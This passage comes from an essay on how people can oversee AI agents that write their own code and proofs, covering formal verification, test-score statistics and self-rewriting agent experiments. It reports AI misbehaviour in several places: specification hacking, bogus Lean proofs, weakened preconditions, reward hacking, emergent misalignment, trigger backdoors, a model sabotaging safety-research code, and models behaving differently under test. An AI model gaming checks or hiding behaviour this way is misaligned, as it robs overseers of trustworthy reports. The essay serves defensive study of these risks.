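2. If it holds after $k$ rounds, the next element goes after everything that is no larger and before everything that is larger. So $r$ is still in order, and it has gained exactly that element.
3. Each round uses up one element, so the loop stops after as many rounds as $x$ has elements. At that point the invariant is the same as the postcondition.

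This short argument covers lists of every length, which no set of tests could do. Proofs about real software run to thousands of lines, so a computer has to check them. In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the proof is a text in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. In languages such as Dafny, the programmer writes the conditions and invariants next to the code, and an automatic solver fills in the routine steps. This saves work, but people must then trust the solver, which is a much larger program than a kernel.

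Neither kind of checker depends on who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense the model writes, and the model has to try again.

The proof guarantees that the sorting routine will eventually produce the right output, but not that it will do so quickly. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent's verified solutions to 127 easy and medium competition programming problems on the competitions' own tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from translating the programs into Python, but the specifications also generally set no limits on time or memory, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easier to prove correct.

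### What to read when an AI wrote both program and proof

The overseer can leave the proof to the checker, and often has to. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove a theorem that can be stated in one line. Mathematicians have known exactly what that line means for centuries. Statements about software are usually longer, and often only their author has examined them.

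People must therefore first judge the statement that was proved. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would also satisfy this statement, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, or readable by other programs that use the format. Part of the evidence that the Lean version agrees with the original library is that it passed the library's ordinary tests.

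The definitions a statement uses matter just as much. Suppose the sorting specification requires `InOrder(y)`, but `InOrder`, defined in another file, compares only the first two elements. The specification would look the same, but the agent could prove a faulty routine correct. Standard definitions can also surprise a reader. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, point out that in Lean, dividing a number by zero gives 0. A theorem that a server's average response time is below some limit would therefore hold for a server that had never answered a request.

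Assumptions can be just as easy to miss. The zlib theorem applies only to data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, because the AI added that limit to complete its proof. In the worst case, the preconditions contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all and any postcondition can be proved. A proof may also contain gaps, since Lean's placeholder `sorry` closes any step without an argument and Dafny's `assume` has a similar effect.

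Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Mejari and colleagues advise readers to expect only three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean's editor marked as correct. The trick used a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was enormous, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while its compiled version gave the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The list of axioms exposed the trick because it contained a fourth item, which amounts to trusting the compiler.

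An overseer also needs to know whether the agent changed the specification. Breen and colleagues' software compares the conditions before and after the agent's work and rejects a file if any original condition has disappeared. It also rejects known ways of skipping a proof, and a language model then checks for subtler tricks, such as a redefinition that makes a condition always true. An agent could still keep every original condition but make the guarantee worthless by adding a precondition that the list is empty. Breen and colleagues' final evaluation therefore also requires the specification to be unmodified.

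A simple precaution is to keep the theorem statements where the agent cannot edit them. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a template that stores them in a separate folder and compares the finished proofs with them. One of the template's tools is Comparator, which, according to Lean, guarantees that the proved theorem has the same statement as the original, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

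None of this helps if the specification was weak from the start. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some programs exploited holes in the specifications instead of solving the problems, which Tan calls specification hacking. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's messages, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. A self-modifying agent whose changes must pass a proof check is in a similar position, because the specification serves as the proxy score and every accepted change rewards whatever satisfied it.

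### The trusted base and the bugs outside the proof

A proof establishes what it appears to only if its trusted base is sound. That base includes the checker, the compiler, the hardware, and the proof's assumptions about how the machine works. In July 2026 the developers of Lean fixed two bugs in its kernel within a week. Either bug could have let someone prove any statement, even a false one. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who had help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first bug, and notes that it did not affect proofs checked with Comparator.

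The second bug did affect them. Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to write a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. The developers say they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a reduced version of the problem, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have the same bug. But the developers add that an attacker can exploit unrelated bugs in both kernels at once, as Kumar demonstrated.

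Independent kernels still make an accidental error much less likely to pass, because both would have to accept it. Deliberate attacks are harder to rule out, and Lean's guidance recommends its strictest procedure, which combines Comparator with external checkers, for high-risk cases such as "unaligned AI". *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year. Reviewers of Kumar's proof, including Claude, could tell that it was not legitimate, but they had good reason to suspect a disproof of a famous conjecture. A false proof that a routine software update is safe might attract less attention.

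The model of the machine is also part of the trusted base. *AUTOSPEC* (Li and Wang, 2026) translates Rust programs into Lean and replaces many of the machine's numbers with ideal ones, which never overflow or need rounding. This makes proofs easier, but the result applies to an idealised program. Suppose a sorting routine compares $a$ with $b$ by checking whether $a-b$ is negative. This always works with ideal numbers, but on a machine with 32-bit numbers that wrap around, subtracting −2,000,000,000 from 2,000,000,000 gives −294,967,296, so the routine treats the larger number as the smaller one.

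Bugs in verified systems tend to turn up in unverified code or where it meets verified code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Earlier random testing of CompCert, a verified C compiler, had found bugs in an unverified part but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The Lean version of zlib has a similar record. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude then fuzzed the code for about 19 hours, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any would crash it. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

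One bug was in the unverified code that reads archive file headers. This code used the size written in the header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested nearly $2^{64}$ bytes of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The sum wrapped around to about 23, so the runtime reserved only that many bytes but allowed the program to write far more.

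These cases are good evidence that verification works where people apply it. They also suggest that an overseer should look first at the points where data enters the verified part and at the code underneath it. An agent looking for a way around a proof would also have reason to look there.

### How far the cost has fallen

The best-known example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann, as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

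Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software by feeding it generated inputs (fuzzing), so each library already had test programs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a size limit would make the tests fail. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

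The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. Reading them at one line per second would take 25 working years. The Rocq checker can confirm that they are valid, so nobody has to take Claude's word for it.

The proofs establish less than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They show that a program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). A sorting routine that always returned an empty list would pass unless some assertion checked its output. The comparison with seL4 is therefore uneven, because the seL4 proof also covered what the system does. The project went further for one program,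 proving that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published format.

A smaller study shows more clearly what people still do. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude to verify 37 published algorithms, most of them about graphs. Claude first rewrote each algorithm as pseudocode, listed the ambiguities and drafted the specification. A person reviewed all three. Once the person approved the specification, the software locked it together with every definition it depended on, including those in libraries, and any later change required explicit human approval.

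Claude then generated the program, tested it on random inputs, and looked for loop invariants and proofs. The person watched the results and stepped in when the approach was not working, for example by telling Claude to collect the facts missing from several unfinished proofs before revising anything. In seven cases where every technique for helping the solver had failed, the checker showed that Claude had been trying to prove a false statement.

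Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. The hardest was for an algorithm that tests whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points. It took 14 days and ran to nearly 10,000 lines, and nobody had reported a machine-checked proof of that algorithm before. The study doesn't record how many hours the person spent or compare the workflow with an alternative. Its algorithms also come with standard textbook definitions, which makes the human part much easier than it would be for software such as a billing system.

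AI models are quickly getting better at proving programs correct. Li and Wang gave eight coding agents 159 programs with specifications written by people. Claude Opus 5.5 proved that 73% of the programs met their specifications, while the older Opus 4.5 had managed 3.8% under the same limits. If this continues, most of the effort in verification will go into deciding what to prove.

### How often specifications are wrong

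For *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used AI models to turn 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, into Lean specifications and programs. Each specification has two versions of the postcondition. One states what a correct output is, and the other is a program that can test an output directly. A separate theorem states that the two always agree.

Before any proofs were attempted, the problems were screened with test cases and with other AI models acting as judges. Attempts to prove agreement then exposed errors that the screening had missed in 31 of the 3,037 problems, about 1%. Separately, people reviewed 300 of the problems in full and found errors in 21. Attempts to prove the programs correct revealed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22, or 7.3%.

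Human review and proof caught largely different errors. In nine of the 300 problems, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed could succeed. The sorting routine could fail in the same way. If users want the newest records first and both versions put the oldest first, the versions agree, and only someone who knows what the users want can notice the mistake. The proof attempts found mistakes in unusual cases that tests and AI judges had missed.

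Breen and colleagues found a similar rate. They had an AI judge review 250 specifications for competition problems, and 14 (5.6%) needed corrections to their meaning. Both sets of problems come with careful descriptions and worked examples. Ordinary requests for software often lack these, so the error rate in a company could well be higher, although these studies did not measure it.

### Reading specifications in place of code

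Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, argues that people should write and own the specifications and let AI systems supply the programs and proofs. A specification defines correctness independently of the AI that wrote the code. With enough effort, an AI can game any fixed set of tests, whereas a proof covers every input. De Moura also wants the checker to be open source and independent of the AI's vendor, since a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

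A specification can be simple. De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that its fast version always gives the same results. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly remove the smallest remaining number and add it to the output. Most programmers could check this slow program in a minute, even if the fast version took a week to understand.

Kleppmann reaches a similar conclusion and compares AI-written code with the machine code that a compiler produces, which programmers hardly ever read. The comparison is incomplete. Programmers can ignore machine code because millions of people use the same compiler and would notice its mistakes, but a specification is often new, and only a few people may ever read it.

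Specifications are also not always short. In Li and Wang's benchmark, the average program is 171 lines of Rust and the average specification is 87 lines of Lean. For one group of programs, the specifications are nearly twice as long as the code. An overseer who reads only the specification of a small program may therefore save little time, and must read a less familiar language.

Machine-checked proof spares overseers much more reading when the code changes often. If a self-modifying agent keeps rewriting its sorting routine and proves that each version meets the same specification, an overseer has to read that specification only once. This makes proof worth using even though some specifications are wrong.

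The harder objection is that people often cannot state exactly what they want. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], and another may want [1, 3, 4], with every 2 removed. Either reading can be specified precisely, but a proof cannot show which one the user meant. For larger systems, people may also disagree with each other about what they want. De Moura notes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, so someone has to decide whose idea of "correct" it expresses.

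Lahiri replies that software can help people discover and express what they want, a task he calls intent formalisation. The result may range from a few examples to a full specification, depending on how much reliability the job needs. He accepts that only the user can finally judge a specification, and looks for ways to make that judgment easier.

One way to check a specification is to test it before any program exists. A good specification should accept known correct outputs and reject altered ones. For the input [3, 1, 2], the postcondition "in order" accepts the correct output [1, 2, 3], but it also accepts the altered output [ ] because it doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements. An automated check of this kind found that a specification for listing the elements two lists share also accepted an empty list every time. Expert reviewers had rated that specification "strong".

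Another way is to ask the user about examples on which possible programs disagree. The TiCoder system, for example, might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user answers no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so it is weak evidence about large systems, where users may not foresee which examples matter. Whether programmers can judge general assertions as well as they judge examples is a separate experimental question.

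### What resists specification in a learned model

Some properties of a trained model are easy to state. For an image classifier $f$, an overseer might require that small changes to a particular image $x$ never change its label:

$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

Proving this for a large model may be impractical, but the statement is clear and doesn't require the label to be right. To state that the classifier recognises every pedestrian, someone would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and people train classifiers largely because nobody can write that definition.

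Honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness are even harder to specify. A specification of honesty would have to relate a model's answers to what the model represents as true, and nobody knows how to define that in terms of its weights. Harmlessness depends on what people do with an answer. Developers can substitute a score from a benchmark or another model for these properties, but a proof would then establish only that the score is high. The same difficulty arises when a model trains its successor and the successor must share its developers' aims.

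The harness is ordinary code, so overseers can specify much of its behavior without understanding the model's weights. They can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text and require, for example, that no text it produces can make the harness delete a log or run a command outside an approved list. A proof of this would hold for every later version of the model, but it would not prevent the model from doing harm with the approved commands.

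The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed moving more of a model's abilities into code that people can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he compares this to a person writing down part of what they know as a Python program, and conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. Any knowledge left in the weights would still have no specification to check it against.

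## Learning theory: how far a test score can be trusted

When nobody can write a specification, a gate usually has to rely on a test score. Learning theory helps explain when to trust that score. A score can be misleading because the test's tasks happened to favour a change, or because the test leaves out something people want. Adding similar tasks helps with the first problem but not the second.

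### How luck can look like progress

Suppose a coding agent would pass half of all tasks of some kind, and a gate estimates this by running the agent on 200 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true pass rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or about 3.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the proposer submits 100 changes that have no effect on the agent's ability. Their scores will average about 50%, but the gate keeps the highest. If the errors are independent, the best of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, so a worthless change will appear to gain about 9 points. This is selection bias, and it grows with the number of attempts:

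| Worthless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points |

If the gate then runs the winner on 200 new tasks, the winner's expected score is 50% again. A held-out test like this works because its tasks were not used to choose the winner.

Real variants of one agent tend to pass and fail many of the same tasks, which reduces the bias. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the best of 100 appears to gain about 4.4 points. An overseer can roughly estimate the noise by running the unmodified agent several times on the same tasks and seeing how much its score varies.

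Comparing two versions task by task also helps. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for pass-or-fail tests that counts only the tasks on which the versions differ. Suppose the new version passes 14 tasks that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one passed, a gain of 4 points on a 200-task test. If the change made no real difference, each of those 20 results would be like a coin flip, and a fair coin gives at least 14 heads in 20 flips about 5.8% of the time. That is modest evidence for a single change, and among 100 worthless changes that each altered 20 results, about six would do at least this well.

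### How many tasks a test needs

Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 that works for any true pass rate. Let $p$ be the true rate, $\hat p$ the measured rate and $n$ the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent samples of the work the agent will face, then

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $k$ changes, the chance that at least one score is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $k$ times as large. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the test needs

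$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tasks. For a margin of 3 points and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.05$. One change then needs $\ln(40)/0.0018$, or about 2,050 tasks, and 1,000 changes need $\ln(40{,}000)/0.0018$, or about 5,900. The requirement grows slowly with the number of changes but quickly with precision, since halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

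The bound is conservative. For a single change, the usual normal approximation requires only about 1,070 tasks, but many agent benchmarks have far fewer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. At a 50% pass rate, one run of 89 tasks has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points.

The calculation for 1,000 changes also assumes that the proposer chose them all before seeing any results. A self-modification loop breaks this assumption, because the proposer uses each round's results to decide what to try next.

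### When the proposer sees the results

Take a test of 200 yes-or-no questions and a proposer that knows none of the answers. It submits 100 sheets of random guesses and learns only the total score of each. Then it does the following:

1. It reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below half. The sheets now agree with the answer key on about 52.8% of the questions.
2. It answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

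The small advantages add up, and the final sheet scores about 71%. On new questions the same procedure would still score 50%. If somebody had fixed all 101 sheets in advance, Hoeffding's bound would have put every score within 14.4 points of its true value with 95% confidence, but the final sheet's score is off by 21 points. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in 2015.

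A proposer can overfit in the same way unintentionally, by keeping and building on whatever raised the score. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) measured the gap between the scores that guided the search and those on held-out questions. The gap was 2.0 points when the proposer got the least feedback and 3.2 points when it got the most, while handwritten harnesses showed no gap. Proposers that could read the questions also quoted them in their code more often than expected by chance.

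In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), 115 of 162 runs ended with a test score below the best validation score during the search. Some of those drops could reflect differences between the validation and test tasks, as the paper acknowledges, so the count alone doesn't measure overfitting.

### Using a test more than once

The standard precaution is to divide the tasks into three sets. The proposer studies its failures on the training tasks, the gate chooses between versions on the validation tasks, and nobody uses the test tasks until the search is over. *VERSE* (2026) follows this scheme and hides the content of the validation tasks from the proposer, but still warns that validation scores can be too high because they guide later edits. Test scores can also become too high if a company looks at the final score and then resumes the search.

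New tasks are expensive, so statisticians have looked for safe ways to reuse old ones. Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed one in *The reusable holdout* (2015). An analyst submits questions to a program that holds the held-out data. If the training and held-out data give roughly the same answer, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If the answers differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times. The analyst can then see when overfitting has happened, but learns few details of the held-out data that could be used to fit it.

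With a stricter gate, the proposer learns only whether each change beat the best version so far. The possible sequences of yes and no answers can be counted, and each leads to one next candidate, so the analysis can treat all possible candidates as if they were fixed in advance. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) allowed 50 attempts and at most seven improvements. About 14 million sequences can lead to the seventh improvement. With the 5% risk split evenly over the seven improvements, measuring the seventh to within 3 points takes about 12,300 tasks.

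Sun and colleagues apply similar counting to whole rounds of candidates. Their gate divides an error budget among all possible histories, so each comparison gets a tiny share. With eight candidates per round and an overall budget of 5%, a candidate in the tenth round, after two acceptances, has an error allowance of about two in a billion.

They tested the gate on a program that classifies forest land. A language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and 50,000 separate examples showed which accepted changes were real improvements. These are the results of 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples:

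| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Equal error budget for every planned comparison | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| Error budget over possible histories | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

About a fifth of the changes accepted by the simplest rule were false improvements, yet that rule produced an equally good program, so the false acceptances must have had little effect on the score. A strict gate is more valuable if each change carries a risk that the score doesn't measure, such as a new permission. The experiment covers a single classification task, so the proportions may not hold for coding agents.

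Bertran and colleagues provide evidence that reusing validation data is often less harmful than the worst case suggests. Their research agents optimised models on eight datasets, seeing only validation scores, and showed no overfitting. They suggest this is because successful strategies are usually simple. A fresh agent given a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens, but no validation data, matched the original result to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

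The results changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Checking whether each result could be reproduced from a short description flagged all 38, along with 6 of the other 64. Overseers can use this check without understanding the agent's code.

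### What a held-out test can miss

A held-out test does not reveal a flaw that its tasks share with the tasks used in the search. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of its 35 search questions, the correct choice was the statement that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. Three different systems for improving harnesses found the shortcut of choosing this statement. One evolved agent then correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the statement, but only 22 of the other 71.

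Ding and colleagues also tried to separate the sources of the gains. They removed the shortcuts they could find from the evolved harnesses and gave the original harnesses as much computing as the evolved ones used. Across the 21 combinations of model, benchmark and system with significant gains, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain on average, and extra computing explained 14%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since most of the gains on one set of real software bugs remained after both adjustments.

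Another precaution is to change the test's format or rules while keeping the tasks the same. *Bad Genius* (2026) argues that because harnesses are programs, they can pick up shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark, and it checks whether gains persist when the benchmark is altered. Designers can also make shortcuts harder to acquire, as *RRSI* (2026) does by limiting how much the proposer may change in one round and removing parts of the harness that persistently fail to help.

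### Why a better score can mean a worse system

Even an exact score on unlimited tasks would be a proxy score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the share of tests a program passes may be a fair guide to its quality until a proposer starts searching for programs that pass.

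*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of this effect in language models. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use it to train other models. Human judgments were too expensive, so the experimenters replaced them with those of a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers against the smaller models. As they did so, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

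One method of optimisation was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gain in gold score approximately followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has disappeared at twice that distance. Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the gold standard was itself a model, so applying the result to real human preferences takes a further inference. An overseer also has no gold model with which to locate the peak, and has to compare the proxy with independent human judgments from time to time.

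More recent theory asks which qualities suffer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees whose bosses measure only part of their work. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. People give quality $i$ the weight $w_i$, while the evaluation gives it $r_i$ if it measures that quality at all. The agent behaves as though the weights were

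$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose people care equally about whether code passes its tests and whether it is easy to maintain, but the evaluation measures only the tests. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split of effort is 50:50. With $w_1 = w_2 = r_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent gives the tests a weight of 1 and maintenance a weight of 0.5, so it splits its effort 80:20 in favor of the tests.

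Wang and Huang prove that in this model an optimised agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than people would want, and usually puts in less. They add that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because the number of possible tool interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. The proof assumes each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so the neglect may be smaller if easily maintained code also passes more tests. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for unmeasured qualities, but a weak basis for predicting how much a particular agent will neglect them.

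A gap between what an agent does and what its user wants can also have causes other than a bad score. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, divide the gap into three parts:

- Approximation error: no harness of the permitted kind can do what the user wants.
- Generalisation error: the harness that best fits the limited feedback is not the best one overall.
- Optimisation error: the updates fail to find the harness that best fits the feedback.

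Gan and colleagues gave a personal assistant notes about its user's preferences, which it had learned from earlier feedback. With no notes, the assistant violated 77% of the applicable preferences. With ten notes, it violated 20%, but with 20 to 150 notes the rate rose to between 25% and 27%. They attribute the rise to spreading a fixed amount of feedback over more notes, which leaves less evidence for each one. But the longest sets repeated notes from a fixed pool, so clutter may also have contributed. How an overseer should respond depends on the cause, because more feedback will not help if, for example, the harness lacks a necessary tool.

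### Changes that nobody can read

When a proposer edits a harness, an overseer who distrusts the score can read the diff and trace what uses each changed line of code. An overseer can't check a change to a model's weights this way, because a single weight contributes to many behaviours, each behaviour depends on a huge number of weights, and the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others.

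Small changes to a model are not necessarily safer than large ones. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues gave a model broadly harmful tendencies with a very simple mathematical change to a single layer. An overseer might therefore prefer to review the training data, which people can at least read.

Two 2025 findings showed the limits of this approach. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the same flawed code came with requests for insecure examples for a security class. A reviewer could have found every flaw in the code without predicting either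 result. Another version of the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, so it would have passed ordinary tests.

In subliminal learning, the training data contain nothing a reviewer could object to. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, who named the effect, had a model that preferred owls generate number sequences, and they removed everything else from its output. A second model trained on these numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect generally required both models to start from the same or nearly the same weights. Self-modifying systems often meet this condition, because a model that generates training data for its next version shares that version's starting weights.

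Later work has found similar effects under more realistic conditions. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat on coding tests from the company's real training, after they had given it documents describing the cheats. In some trials, the model went on to sabotage code for safety research. Training against a weak test can therefore do more damage than adding a useless change to a harness. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

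Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can provide some evidence that is not in the training data or the model's answers. OpenAI researchers compared models before and after the kind of training that Betley and Tan's team had used, and found an internal pattern associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern in a normal model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in a retrained model reduced them. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

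These methods work best when investigators know roughly what to look for. The teams knew that something was hidden in the model, but an overseer of a routine update doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Finding a suspicious pattern is a good reason to stop an update, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the update is safe. Recent models also often detect that they may be in a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

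### Questions to put to a reported gain

Suppose a company reports that an agent raised its own score from 50% to 58% on a test of 200 tasks. The overseer should first ask how many changes the agent tried, including abandoned runs. If it tried 60, and their errors were independent, the best one would appear to gain about 8 points even if none of them helped.

Next, overseers need a comparison of the old and new versions on tasks that played no part in the search, including how many tasks each version won. They also need to know who has used those tasks before, and whether the proposer saw the tasks' content, their scores or only the gate's decisions. A breakdown by task type may show that the whole gain comes from one kind of question, as it could have on LiveMath.

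The overseer should also ask how well the old version could do with the same computing budget. In the Terminal-Bench study by Wang and colleagues, giving the original harness several attempts at each task worked better on average than evolving a new one. If the new version still scores higher in that comparison, a fresh agent can try to reproduce the gain from a short description, without access to the test.

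Someone has to identify what the test score doesn't measure and check a sample of the work for it. For a change to a model's weights, the overseer needs to know which model generated the training data and whether that model and the one being trained share a starting point. The tests should also cover subjects unrelated to the training.

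## Experiments on agents that rewrite themselves, and the parts kept fixed

Researchers who let an agent rewrite itself usually prevent it from changing some parts of the system, typically the model's weights and the program that grades the results. The parts they keep fixed and the rule for deciding which changes to keep affect both how well the agent performs and how much people can learn from its score.

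### Keeping the versions that score best

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code to produce a child. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran 80 iterations over about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%.

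The agent could rewrite any of its own Python code, including the tools it used for rewriting. It could not change the language model, the benchmark, or the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Each child first attempted ten tasks, which showed whether it could still edit code. If it could, it attempted 50 more, and only the strongest went on to another 140. Every child that could still edit code stayed in the archive, even if it scored poorly. This proved useful, because the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents.

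Two comparison runs help explain the gain. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as editing particular lines instead of whole files, and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a problem. They also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the evolved one 59.5%.

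A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A drop like this is expected when agents are repeatedly selected for their scores on the same tasks. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so most of the gain carried over to the full benchmark.

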